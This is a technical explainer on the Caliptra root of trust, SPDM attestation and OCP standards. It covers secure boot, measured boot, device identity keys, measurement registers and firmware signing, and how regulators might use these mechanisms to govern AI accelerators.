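# Caliptra, OCP and SPDM: attested accelerator firmware and its possible use for AI governance

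## What accelerator firmware is and what the three standards do

Accelerator firmware is the low-level code that starts and runs the internal controllers of an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run large AI models. Since 2019 the computer industry has been building tools that let an outsider check which firmware a chip is running. Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip makers build into data-centre chips. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets a chip prove its identity and report its firmware. The Open Compute Project (OCP), a community of data-centre operators and their suppliers, writes the requirements and runs the audit scheme used to combine such parts into a working server. The companies behind this work wanted to protect their cloud customers' data. A regulator might want to use the same tools to control what accelerators may run.

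### What the firmware controls

An accelerator such as a GPU is a system on a chip (SoC). It combines a large array of arithmetic units with memory interfaces, links to other chips, and a few small processors that manage the rest. The firmware runs on these small processors. At power-on, it sets voltages and clock speeds, tunes the connection to memory, and brings up the links to the host computer and neighbouring accelerators. It then monitors temperature and power sensors, slows the chip when it runs too hot, handles hardware errors and, in many designs, distributes the work that users submit. Users don't write the firmware; their programs sit a layer above it and consist of kernels, which are small routines for the arithmetic units.

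Whoever controls the firmware can change a power cap or a limit on link speed if the firmware sets it by loading a number into a register. This doesn't apply to limits that the maker has fixed in the silicon. Firmware often also governs the debug ports, through which an engineer can halt a processor and read its memory. Such access is a weak point in servers. The baseboard management controller, a small diagnostic computer inside nearly every server, has privileged interfaces for pulling debug data out of the CPUs. In 2022, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, and his colleague Bryan Kelly described those interfaces as targets for attacks that get around conventional defences.

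The firmware also supplies most of the host computer's information about an accelerator, including how busy it is, how hot it is and which firmware version it runs. Someone who installs a modified version can make it report the old version number, so the reported number can't prove that the firmware is unmodified. Another component, which the firmware cannot alter, has to examine the firmware before it runs. Engineers call that component a root of trust. Every other check on the device depends on the assumption that the root of trust behaves correctly.

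### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 384 bits long in one common version. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so comparing the hashes of two firmware images is as good as comparing the images themselves.

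A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the hash of a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that file and that key. The signature shows who approved the file, but the file may still have flaws.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. Certificates form chains, in which the chip maker's top key signs a certificate for a factory key, and the factory key signs one for an individual chip. Someone who trusts the top key can check each signature in the chain to verify the key of a chip they have never dealt with.

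ROM (read-only memory) holds code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip's circuitry. Nobody can change this code afterwards, so ROM is the natural place for the first instructions a chip runs, but any mistake in the code lasts as long as the chip does.

Fuses are tiny elements that can be set once and never unset. Chip makers use them to store secrets unique to each chip and the hash of the public key that verifies the firmware's signature. Because fuses can't be unset, a row of them can also serve as a counter that only goes up, which a chip can use to reject older firmware.

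### Blocking, recording and reporting

One example of accelerator firmware is the image $P$, the program for the controller that sets an accelerator's power limit. The vendor compiles $P$, computes its hash, $H(P)$, and signs the hash. The chip's fuses hold the hash of the vendor's public key.

*Secure boot* blocks firmware that fails a signature check. At power-on, the ROM reads the firmware image $P$, its signature and a public key from storage. It lets the controller start only if the key matches the hash in the fuses and the signature matches $P$. Changing even one instruction in $P$ changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches and the boot stops. However, an older image $P_0$ with a genuine signature and a known security hole passes the same check unless the fuse counter excludes it. Secure boot also gives parties outside the chip no evidence of which firmware ran.

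*Measured boot* records. Before $P$ runs, the root of trust computes $m = H(P)$, the measurement, and folds it into a protected register $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two values end to end. Later code can fold in more values, but it has no feasible way to steer the register to a value that leaves $m$ out, short of a reset that starts the whole boot again. With measured boot alone a tampered image would run. It would also leave its own hash behind.

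In *attestation*, the chip reports its measurements to a verifier, the party or service that checks them. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number along with its measurements, using a key that a certificate chain ties to that particular chip. The verifier checks the chain and the signature, then compares $m$ with a reference value, the hash of the approved firmware. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier good report. If the chip is running the old image, the verifier finds $H(P_0)$ in the report and can reject that image, even though secure boot accepted it.

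Attestation can restrict a device only if someone withholds something the device needs until it sends a good report. The oldest familiar example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a machine's keys and records measurements of its firmware so that the machine can later prove that nobody has altered the firmware (Help Net Security, *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*, 2026). A TPM can keep a secret locked unless the boot measurements match the expected values. Russinovich and Kelly describe a newer example, Hydra, a management controller that Microsoft designed with the chip maker Nuvoton. Hydra gets temporary access to a debug interface only after it has attested. A regulator who relied on attestation would need something comparable to withhold.

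### Who does what

Caliptra is the part inside the chip. The project's home page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes it as the specification, silicon logic, ROM and firmware for a root of trust that gives an SoC identity, measured boot and attestation, and it names GPUs among the intended chips. One reason to put this inside the SoC is consistency. According to the Open Compute Project, roots of trust had offered different properties, and the industry had worked around this by adding separate security chips to the motherboard. A separate chip also has exposed wiring, and Russinovich and Kelly note that an attacker with physical access can target the bus between a CPU and its TPM to falsify measurements.

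A chip maker needs more than Caliptra to secure a chip. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* points out that an open specification alone doesn't get a chip through certification or into production. Rambus, a supplier of chip designs, sells a secure processor and protected memory to go around Caliptra, along with defences against attackers who read secrets from power use or disturb the circuit at a chosen moment. Two accelerators could therefore contain the same Caliptra core and still differ a lot in how well they resist an attack.

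SPDM, maintained by the industry association DMTF, is a protocol for querying the chip. One device requests a certificate or measurements, and the other answers in a standard format over whatever physical link connects them. The device that answers may contain Caliptra or a vendor's own root of trust. According to the scope statement in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), SPDM provides information for enforcing security policy but "does not specify individual policy decisions". Someone else has to decide which measurements are acceptable and what happens to a device that reports any others.

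OCP works at the platform level. Caliptra began at OCP, which still publishes the major revisions of its specification, while CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware project of the Linux Foundation, hosts the code. OCP also runs an audit programme, S.A.F.E., in which independent reviewers examine hardware and firmware under a common framework so that customers don't each have to repeat the same assessment. This description of the programme comes from PUFsecurity (2026), a vendor announcing its own approval, but it is uncontroversial.

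Current work on device identity shows how the three efforts depend on each other. Data-centre operators and their tenants want to install their own identity certificates on hardware, alongside the vendor's. SPDM had no complete standard way to do this, so each vendor needed its own integration. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), a new Device Identity Provisioning specification defines the exchange. Early adopters can already send it through SPDM's vendor-defined messages, OCP is pressing to have it included in SPDM itself, and Caliptra is among the designs likely to adopt it. A governance feature could in principle be added the same way, though identity provisioning had the advantage that the parties who wanted it buy the hardware.

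### Release history

The dates below come from the change log in DMTF's specification, the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's slide deck *Caliptra*, and the announcements cited below the table. DMTF's *libspdm*, the reference code for SPDM, lists the messages added in each version.

| Date | Caliptra | SPDM |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | | First public draft |
| October 2019 | | 1.0: certificates, challenges, measurements |
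| July 2020 | | 1.1: encrypted sessions |
| November 2021 | | 1.2: installing certificates, large messages |
| October 2022 | 0.5: draft specification and initial code | |
| April 2023 | | 1.3: event notices, log of measurements |
| February 2024 | 1.0: identity, measurement, attestation | |
| September 2024 | 1.1: faster signature checks, bug fixes | |
| April 2025 | 2.0: vendor secure boot, a controller for the vendor's own firmware | |
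| May 2025 | | 1.4: algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers |
| October 2025 | 2.1: quantum-resistant key exchange, key management for storage | |
| December 2025 | | Separate Authorization Specification 1.0 |
| February 2026 | | ISO/IEC 25706 |

SPDM came more than three years before Caliptra. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec*, a notice of the May 2019 draft, gives the aim as aligning how components authenticate themselves across the industry, in a form that other standards bodies could cite. A fuller draft, 0.95, followed that September (Firmware Security, *DMTF releases SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) 0.95 spec*, 2019). AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra 0.5 through OCP on 18 October 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2022), and CHIPS Alliance took in the project that December (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). CHIPS Alliance (2025)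 announced Caliptra 2.1 on 15 October 2025. The release consists of RTL, the circuit description from which engineers build a chip, so it can go into future products but changes nothing in accelerators that customers already own.

Caliptra and SPDM have both moved from reporting towards control. Caliptra 1.0 and 1.1 ran only in what CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* calls passive mode, recording and attesting while the SoC's own controller handled the boot. Version 1.2 added a command that checks firmware against a signed list, and 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra can act as the chip's full root of trust. For SPDM, the Authorization Specification that DMTF (2025) announced lets a device verify that whoever sends a request has permission to use a protected function. These additions serve vendors and operators, but enforcing a rule imposed from outside would require much the same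 features.

DMTF wrote the SPDM text, but ISO/IEC 25706 makes it an international standard, which might matter to a treaty body that wanted something neutral to cite. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) has no section on the quantum-resistant key exchange found in SPDM 1.4, so it is probably based on an earlier version.

Caliptra 2.1 and SPDM 1.4 are the latest versions with a confirmed release. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance advertised October talks on Caliptra 2.2, whose main addition is a USB connection for loading firmware at boot. It also described the identity work as "anticipated" for SPDM 1.5. An unofficial mirror of DMTF's reference code mentions SPDM 1.4.1, which under DMTF's numbering would contain only corrections and clarifications.

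Old versions of SPDM also stay in circulation. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2026) is a new revision of version 1.0, dated 3 April 2026. When a newer device connects to an older one, both use only the features of the older version. A governance feature added in, say, version 1.6 would be unavailable in every exchange with a device that supports only 1.4.

### Governance admission policies

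A *governance admission policy* is a governing party's rule about which firmware or workloads an accelerator may run. The governing party is a regulator, a treaty body or another outsider, not the chip's vendor or owner. A workload is the computation a user submits, including its kernels. Two invented examples show how different such rules can be.

A treaty might, for example, limit how fast accelerators may exchange data, to make very large training clusters impractical. The treaty body would inspect three firmware images for one accelerator model, confirm that each enforces the limit, and allow that accelerator to boot only those three. The policy would then be a list of three hashes. Secure boot could block any other image, or attestation could reveal that the accelerator had booted one.

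Suppose a regulator forbids training runs on more than 10,000 accelerators unless the job carries a licence signed by the regulator. Enforcing this rule requires a mechanism that can recognise the job as training, count the chips it uses and check the licence. Hashes are much less useful for identifying workloads than for identifying firmware. A vendor ships a modest number of firmware images, but any user can write a new workload at any time, and a trivial edit changes a program's hash without changing what the program does.

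Whether Caliptra, SPDM and OCP's requirements could support policies like these is an engineering question. A signature check works the same way whoever holds the key, but Caliptra gives signing roles to the vendor and the owner, and a governing party is neither. Whether the standards' makers would allow this use depends on the interests of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which founded Caliptra and together sell and operate a large share of the accelerators that such a policy would restrict.

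## Device identity and measured boot in Caliptra

A verifier who receives an attestation needs to know which chip signed it and whether the hashes inside it are true. Caliptra links the two by making a chip's signing keys depend on the firmware it has loaded. The chip recomputes these keys at every cold boot (a start from a powered-off state). The Caliptra 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025) gives a time of under 200 milliseconds for this and an area of about a quarter of a square millimetre for the whole Caliptra block. Large accelerators measure hundreds of square millimetres, so Caliptra takes up a tiny fraction of the chip.

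CHIPS Alliance's specification for revision 2.1 is the newest public text, and it is unfinished. It is still marked "Version 0.1" and contains several FIXME notes, including one to update the list of fuses for Caliptra 2.0 and subsystem mode. The revision 1.0 text was marked "Version 1.0". No later edition of the 2.1 text seems to be public, although the 2.1 circuit code is already out. The identity chain is essentially the same in the 2.0 and 2.1 texts, but details could still change.

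### From a fused secret to a device identity

Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. DICE needs a function $F(s, x)$ that mixes a secret $s$ with data $x$ to give a new secret. Nobody can compute the new secret without knowing $s$, or recover $s$ from it. Caliptra builds $F$ from a keyed hash. Each boot stage uses $F$ to make a secret for the next stage, then erases its own.

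The chain starts with the *unique device secret* (UDS), a random 512-bit number that the factory burns into the chip's fuses in scrambled form. On a cold boot, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the UDS and puts it in the key vault, a store that the cryptographic circuits can use but software can't read. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, the ROM then computes

$$S_I = F(\text{UDS}, \text{label})$$

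where the label is a fixed piece of text, and erases the UDS from the vault. From $S_I$ it generates a key pair, the IDevID (initial device identity). In fact it generates two pairs, one conventional and one meant to withstand quantum computers, and does the same at every later stage. No randomness enters the calculation, so the chip arrives at the same IDevID on every boot and never has to store the private key.

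During manufacturing, Caliptra outputs the IDevID public key, and the vendor signs a certificate for it to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The certificate is effectively permanent, since it expires on the last day of the year 9999. The vendor can't renew the identity if someone steals the UDS.

That weakness is the reason for the LDevID (local device identity), which the owner can renew. Leaving out another fixed label, its secret is

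$$S_L = F(S_I, E)$$

where $E$ is the *field entropy*, 32 bytes of fuses that the owner can fill after delivery. The 2.1 text divides them into two slots of 16 bytes. CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 edition contradicts itself here, giving four slots of eight bytes in one paragraph and two of 16 in another, but the total is the same. Once the ROM has the LDevID key, it signs a certificate for it with the IDevID key and then erases the IDevID private key.

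If a thief obtains the UDS while a chip is in transit, the thief can compute the IDevID private key and impersonate the chip. When the chip arrives, the owner instructs it to program one slot. The chip should mix the owner's input with its own random numbers and burn the result into the fuses, which gives it a new LDevID at the next reset. The thief can't compute this key without knowing $E$. From then on, the owner accepts only reports that trace back to the registered LDevID.

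This leaves a gap on the day of registration, when the thief can use the stolen IDevID to sign a false LDevID. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to rely on the IDevID signature alone at that point. LDevID certificates have no revocation service, so owners have to keep their own list of the ones they accept. Someone who buys the chip second-hand may find both slots already full. The chip still works in that case, and also if nobody ever programs a slot, but then the LDevID gives no more protection than the IDevID.

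A regulator keeping a register of accelerators would have to choose between the IDevID and the LDevID. The IDevID stays the same for the life of the chip but depends entirely on the vendor's factory. The LDevID can change whenever the owner fills a slot, so a register of LDevIDs would need a rule requiring owners to report changes. Caliptra lets an owner's certificate authority sign a certificate for either key, and it would be cryptographically possible for a regulator to issue one too.

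### Why changed firmware gives a different key

So far the chain contains no firmware. The next link adds the *first mutable code* (FMC), the first piece of Caliptra's own firmware that isn't fixed in ROM. The ROM checks the signatures on the firmware and won't start an image that fails. It then records the chip's security settings, the vendor's and owner's public keys and the hash of the FMC in a register called PCR0, and computes

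$$S_F = F(S_L, \text{PCR0})$$

This secret produces the *FMC alias key*. The ROM signs a certificate for the alias key with the LDevID key, lists the measurements in the certificate, and erases the LDevID private key. The FMC then repeats the step for the *runtime firmware*, the code that serves requests for as long as the chip is on:

$$S_R = F(S_F, H(\text{runtime firmware}))$$

The FMC signs a certificate for the resulting *runtime alias key* and hands $S_R$ to the runtime firmware, but keeps $S_F$ back.

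An attacker with stolen signing keys might replace a chip's usual first-stage image $f$ with a modified image $f'$. The two hashes differ, so PCR0 differs and $S_F$ takes an unrelated value. The chip now has a new alias key, with a certificate that lists the hash of $f'$. To produce a signature that a verifier would attribute to $f$, the attacker would need the old alias key. Even with complete control of the firmware, the attacker can't compute that key, because doing so requires $S_L$, which the ROM has already overwritten in the key vault with the new $S_F$.

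The same thing happens with legitimate updates. A verifier that stored last month's alias key would reject the chip after an ordinary bug fix, so it has to store the LDevID or a certificate authority's key and follow the certificates from there.

Caliptra's runtime firmware offers a service, the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), that derives the last keys in the chain, called *leaf keys*, from the runtime secret and the measurements collected so far. An SPDM responder elsewhere on the SoC can have the DPE sign its replies with a leaf key.

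| Key | What goes into it | Who or what signs its certificate | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | UDS | The vendor | Nothing in normal use |
| LDevID | IDevID secret, field entropy | IDevID key | The owner programs a slot |
| FMC alias | LDevID secret, PCR0 | LDevID key | New first-stage code, security settings or signing keys |
| Runtime alias | FMC alias secret, runtime firmware hash | FMC alias key | Any of the above, or new runtime firmware |
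| DPE leaf | Runtime alias secret, update history, SoC measurements | Runtime alias key | Any of the above, or new SoC firmware |

Before its debug port opens, Caliptra clears its secrets and replaces the UDS, from which it derives its identity keys, with a well-known debug value. A chip in that state therefore can't sign with its production identity keys.

Keys that change with every update are inconvenient for storing data, so Caliptra has a separate *key ladder* for stored data. It uses the firmware's security version number (SVN), which the vendor raises after fixing a serious flaw. The ROM starts from a value derived from $S_L$ and applies a one-way function once for every step between the highest possible SVN and the current one. If the highest were 10, firmware with SVN 7 would get the value after three steps, and firmware with SVN 6 the value after four. The newer firmware can apply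 the function once more to read data that the older version encrypted, but the older firmware can't reverse the function to read the newer version's data. A chip that has run SVN 6 at any time since its last cold boot gets only the SVN 6 key until the next cold boot.

### The measurement registers

Caliptra has 32 measurement registers of 384 bits each, called *platform configuration registers* (PCRs) after those in the TPM. Software can't write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, which is the folding step of measured boot and replaces the old value with $H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$, where $m$ is the new measurement and $H$ is the hash function SHA-384. This formula is the TPM's; CHIPS Alliance doesn't write one out for Caliptra, but compares the mechanism to a TPM's. Extending with $x$ and then $y$ gives a different value from extending with $y$ and then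 $x$.

PCR0, for example, gets four extensions at boot. If $q$ stands for the security settings, $v$ and $o$ for the vendor's and owner's key hashes, and $f$ now for the hash of the FMC, it ends up as

$$\text{PCR0} = H(H(H(H(0 \,\|\, q) \,\|\, v) \,\|\, o) \,\|\, f)$$

where 0 is the cleared register. The settings include the debug state, the SVN, and whether someone has switched off the protection against older firmware. A verifier can therefore detect a chip with the right firmware and the wrong settings.

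| Register | Kind | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current | FMC and ROM settings |
| PCR1 | Cumulative | History of the same |
| PCR2 | Current | Runtime firmware and its manifest |
| PCR3 | Cumulative | History of the same |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Open to other uses | Values that SoC software adds by command |
| PCR31 | Cumulative | Measurements that the SoC deposits |

Caliptra has current and cumulative registers because of *hitless updates*, which replace its firmware without a reboot. Cloud operators want such updates because a reboot interrupts their customers. When an update arrives, Caliptra clears a current register before extending it, so the register describes only the latest firmware. It clears a cumulative register only on a cold boot, so each update extends the existing value.

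Only the runtime firmware can change in this way, so PCR3 holds most of the interesting history. A new FMC would need a new alias certificate, and the LDevID key that signs it no longer exists by then. CHIPS Alliance ruled out hitless updates of the FMC because keeping that key in the chip after boot would give attackers something to steal.

### Detecting a bad version after the fact

The specification gives an example with three versions of the runtime firmware. Versions A and C seem good, but version B has a known flaw. A chip boots into A, takes a hitless update to B, and then another to C. A remote verifier needs to determine whether the chip has run B since its cold boot.

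Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three measurements. PCR2 now holds $H(0 \,\|\, c)$, the same value as in a chip that went straight from A to C. Comparing the boot version with the current version doesn't help either, since both chips started with A and now run C. PCR3 does tell them apart:

$$\text{A to B to C:}\quad H(H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b) \,\|\, c)$$

$$\text{A to C:}\quad H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, c)$$

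A hash doesn't show what went into it, so the verifier also needs a log that lists the measurements in order. The verifier sends a fresh random number and receives six things in return:

1. A certificate for the LDevID, from the owner or through the vendor's IDevID.
2. A certificate for the FMC alias key, with the FMC's measurements, signed with the LDevID key.
3. A certificate for the runtime alias key, with the current runtime measurement, signed with the FMC alias key.
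4. A certificate for a leaf key, with the value of PCR3, signed with the runtime alias key.
5. The log.
6. The verifier's random number, signed with the leaf key.

The verifier checks the certificates in order. The LDevID certificate identifies the chip. The FMC certificate shows that the first-stage code is acceptable, which matters because this code measures the runtime firmware. The runtime certificate shows that version C is running. If version B were still running, the certificate would contain B's measurement instead. B could not change that measurement, because the FMC measures each new version before starting it.

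Next the verifier recomputes PCR3 from the log. It starts from zero, extends with $a$, $b$ and $c$, and gets the value in the leaf certificate, so it knows that $b$ was measured between $a$ and $c$. If an owner deleted $b$ from the log, the recomputed value would not match the certificate. The log therefore needs no protection, and anyone can store it. The signed random number shows that the report is fresh.

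B had full control of Caliptra's runtime firmware while it ran, so it could have tampered with the measurements of other SoC components, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory. It couldn't remove its own entry from PCR3. CHIPS Alliance also argues that B couldn't have corrupted C, since each new version treats the memory contents it inherits as possibly malicious. But C reads PCR3 and puts the value in the certificate, so that value may be false if an attacker has exploited an undiscovered flaw in C.

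The history also ends at the next cold boot. An owner could run B for a month, switch the chip off, and start it again with C. PCR3 would then hold $H(0 \,\|\, c)$, with no trace of B. This may not matter to a cloud operator checking for a security hole, because the restart clears whatever B left in the chip's memory, but it would matter to a regulator if B had lifted a limit on the chip during that month. The regulator would have to challenge the chip at unpredictable times, keep the answers, and treat a missing answer as a possible violation.

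The update history affects the leaf keys as well as the certificates, so a chip with a different history can't access a secret locked to one leaf key, for instance in a separate TPM. This can also lock out an honest operator, because a chip updated from version A to B to C has a different leaf key after it reboots straight into C. Caliptra can predict the key that the chip will have after the reboot, and the operator can lock the secret to that key in advance. The prediction works only if the same Caliptra firmware will run after the reboot.

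Caliptra keeps a similar history for other controllers on the SoC, and adds a counter for restarts. If an accelerator's power controller boots with firmware A, restarts once, updates to B, and restarts twice more, the counter will be at 4. The log will contain only two entries, "A at 0" and "B at 2", but the verifier can use the counter to reconstruct the full history as A, A, B, B, B. For these controllers, though, Caliptra depends on other parts of the chip to supply the measurements.

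### What passive mode leaves to the rest of the chip

In passive mode, Caliptra measures only its own firmware. At power-on, the SoC's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start together. The SoC's ROM waits for a ready signal and fetches the first firmware image. If the image is Caliptra's, the SoC passes it to Caliptra, which checks and measures it. If the image is the SoC's own, the SoC's ROM hashes it, sends the hash to Caliptra with a "stash measurement" command, and starts the image. Each piece of SoC firmware then hashes the next one, sends Caliptra the hash, and starts it.

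Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight such measurements before Caliptra's runtime firmware starts. If the SoC sends more, it must disable attestation until the next cold boot, because the record would be incomplete.

Caliptra receives a hash of the code, not the code itself. Suppose the SoC's boot code loads $P'$, a modified version of the image $P$ that sets an accelerator's power limit, but sends $H(P)$. Caliptra records $H(P)$ and signs it. Every certificate is valid, the random number is fresh, and the measurement matches the reference value, so the verifier cannot tell that $P'$ is running.

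The threat table in CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification has a row for attacks on the boot measurements, in which someone changes them on their way to Caliptra or the SoC sends false ones. This is the only row that doesn't name a countermeasure. The specification is a draft and a later version may add one, but the gap is consistent with other parts of the text, which make the SoC or platform responsible for the integrity of everything outside Caliptra's own firmware.

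This doesn't mean that any piece of bad firmware can hide. Call the SoC's ROM stage 0 and the later images stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stage 0 measures stage 1 before starting it, so if stage 0 works correctly, a malicious stage 1 appears in the record under its true hash. If stage 1 is on the verifier's approved list and behaves as written, its measurement of stage 2 is true as well, and so on up the chain. To run $P'$ unnoticed, an attacker therefore has to do one of three things:

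- get a vendor to build a ROM that sends false hashes, or find a mistake in an existing one;
- exploit a flaw in an approved stage after Caliptra has recorded it, and send false hashes from there;
- interfere with the connection between the SoC's boot code and Caliptra.

The middle option seems the most realistic for an owner without the vendor's help. A measurement records the code as it was loaded, so it can't show whether someone took control of it afterwards. The protection offered by a list of approved firmware is limited by the worst flaw in any firmware on the list.

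Subsystem mode narrows the gap because Caliptra itself hashes the firmware for the MCU, the vendor's platform controller, reading it from memory that the MCU can't access at that point. The SoC therefore can't supply a false hash for this image. For the remaining images, the MCU's firmware sends the data through Caliptra's hashing circuit, and Caliptra signals whether each may run. The vendor still designs the circuitry that must keep those images from running until Caliptra signals that they may, and the vendor's ROM still supplies the measurements of anything it loads before Caliptra's firmware is running.

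### What a valid report proves

A valid report from a chip in passive mode is strong evidence about Caliptra's own firmware. It shows that a holder of the chip's secrets just answered the challenge, and it identifies the firmware versions Caliptra is running and those it has run since the cold boot. For the accelerator's other firmware, including most of what a governing party would care about, the report contains the hashes supplied by the SoC's boot code. These match the running firmware only if that boot code worked correctly.

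Both parts depend on the vendor. The vendor signs the IDevID certificates and could sign one for a key held in software rather than in a chip. That software could then report any firmware. In Caliptra 1.0, an outsider in the supply chain might also have obtained such a certificate by inserting a false request into the factory's queue. The 2.1 ROM attaches a keyed hash to each request so that the factory can recognise false ones, but this doesn't stop the vendor from certifying a software key itself.

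The vendor also must not keep a copy of the UDS, because anyone with a copy could compute the whole key chain of a chip whose owner has programmed no field entropy. In passive mode, equipment outside Caliptra generates the UDS and the factory programs it into the fuses, so somebody could record it on the way. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the UDS inside the chip with its own random number generator, which is considerably safer.

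Caliptra also relies on the SoC to signal whether the chip is in a debug state. The vendor designs that signal, the SoC's ROM, and the wiring between Caliptra and the SoC. Caliptra's code is open to inspection, and CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt it unmodified, but neither applies to the parts the vendor designs.

CHIPS Alliance points out that vendors have reasons to implement the identity chain correctly, since it also protects confidential computing and the handling of returned chips. These reasons hold as long as the customer wants accurate reports, but they are weaker if the customer would prefer to evade a rule or if the vendor's own government opposes the rule.

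A governing party could reduce its dependence on the factory by sending an inspector to watch the owner program the field entropy and register the new LDevID. A leaked UDS would then no longer be enough to forge that chip's reports, provided the SoC's fuse-burning code kept no copy of the entropy. The inspection would not prevent false measurements, because the vendor's boot code supplies the hashes regardless of which key signs them.

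## Who decides which firmware may run

An attestation shows a verifier which firmware a chip has loaded, but by then the firmware is already running. To keep unwanted firmware from starting, a chip has to check signatures first. Caliptra recognises two signers, the vendor and the owner. In passive mode, their signatures control only Caliptra's own firmware. In subsystem mode, they also control the rest of the accelerator's firmware, including the code that sets power and link limits, if the vendor has designed the chip to wait for Caliptra's approval.

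### The checks on Caliptra's own firmware

Caliptra's firmware bundle contains the first mutable code (FMC), the runtime firmware and a firmware manifest. The manifest consists of a preamble with public keys and signatures, a header, and a table of contents. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, the signatures cover only the header. This is enough to authenticate the images, because the header contains the hash of the table and the table contains the hash of each image.

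On a cold boot, the ROM makes the following checks, and the boot fails if any of them does:

1. *Vendor keys.* The preamble contains key descriptors, which list the hashes of the public keys the vendor may sign with. The ROM hashes the descriptors and compares the result with the value in the fuses. It then checks that the keys used for this bundle are on the list.
2. *Owner keys.* The ROM hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash, if the chip has one.
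3. *Revocation.* The ROM looks in the fuses to see whether anyone has disabled the vendor keys in use.
4. *Vendor signatures.* The ROM checks them against the header.
5. *Owner signatures.* The ROM checks these too.
6. *Table of contents.* Its hash must match the one in the header.
7. *Images.* The hashes of the FMC and the runtime firmware must match those in the table.
8. *Security version.* The firmware's SVN must be at least as high as the counter in the fuses.

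Each party signs twice, once with the conventional ECDSA algorithm and once with either LMS or ML-DSA, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. A bundle therefore carries four signatures, all of which must be valid.

If the chip has an owner hash, it runs only firmware that both the vendor and the owner have signed. CHIPS Alliance wants the two signatures to carry equal weight, so that the vendor can vouch for the firmware and the owner can control updates. A governing party that persuades the vendor to release stricter firmware therefore still needs the owner to sign it, and an owner who prefers the old version can decline.

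The vendor can't make the old version expire either. In its part of the header, the vendor can set an end date for the certificates that Caliptra issues, after which verifiers should stop accepting them. But the owner can override that date in another field, which only the owner's signature covers.

If a chip's fuses are still blank, the ROM accepts a mismatch in the vendor's key hash and ignores the SVN, so that the factory can load test firmware. The FMC alias certificate marks such a chip as "not configured", and a verifier should reject it.

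### A chip with no owner key in its fuses

A chip maker may leave out the owner fuses, and an owner who has them may leave them blank. If the owner hash is all zeros, the ROM skips only the comparison in step 2. It still requires an owner's signature, but checks it with whatever public key came in the bundle. Anyone who can deliver firmware to the chip can therefore generate a key pair, put the public key in the preamble and sign with the private one. The vendor's signature is then the only effective check. An intruder can't run new firmware of their own, but can choose any of the vendor's releases that the fuses still permit.

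Caliptra stores the owner key until the next cold boot. If an accelerator boots with a bundle signed with the operator's key A and an intruder then sends a hitless update signed with key B, the ROM rejects the update because the owner key has changed. To load the bundle signed with B, the intruder would have to cut the power and deliver it at the next cold boot. The measurements in PCR0 and in the FMC alias certificate would then depend on B instead of A, so a verifier who expects A could reject the chip. The measurements also include a flag that shows whether the owner hash came from fuses.

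A regulator could require every owner to program these fuses, but this would mainly protect owners from intruders. It would not restrict the owners themselves, because they hold the keys.

### Withdrawing keys and old versions

The vendor can list up to four ECDSA keys, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. With Caliptra's settings, each LMS key can make at most $2^{15}$ (32,768) signatures. Each key has one revocation fuse. If a thief steals ECDSA key 0, the vendor signs a new bundle with key 1 and has the fuse for key 0 set. From then on, the ROM rejects everything signed with key 0, including the vendor's genuine older releases.

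Replacing a stolen vendor key requires a cold boot, because a hitless update must use the same vendor keys as the firmware it replaces. Someone must also program the fuse on every chip, and the stolen key still works on a chip until its fuse is set. CHIPS Alliance requires the SoC to check that anyone programming fuses in the field is authorized, mainly to stop an attacker from disabling chips, but lets the vendor design that check.

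The owner has no revocation fuses. The architecture specification describes the owner hash as covering a list of keys, to allow rotation, but the 2.1 bundle has room for only one owner key of each type. An owner who needs a different key must go through ownership transfer.

The SVN can block genuine firmware with a known flaw. If the fuse counter is at 5 and the chip runs firmware with SVN 7, the operator can return to firmware with SVN 6 or 5 when an update causes trouble, but not to SVN 4. CHIPS Alliance calls this ability critical for hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators. Once someone raises the counter to 7, firmware with SVN 5 or 6 can never run on that chip again. Each counter must be able to count to at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use the steps sparingly.

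Even after a fix is released, the flawed version can therefore still run until someone raises the counter. In subsystem mode, the MCU's firmware may program fuses, so a vendor could write that firmware to raise the counter automatically after a successful update. In passive mode, the vendor needs another mechanism.

A fuse can also turn off the SVN check. It is meant for platforms where a separate security chip handles old versions, and someone can set it at the factory or later. A chip with this fuse set accepts any old bundle with valid signatures from keys still in use. The setting is recorded in PCR0, so a verifier can at least detect it.

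### Passive and subsystem mode as enforcement

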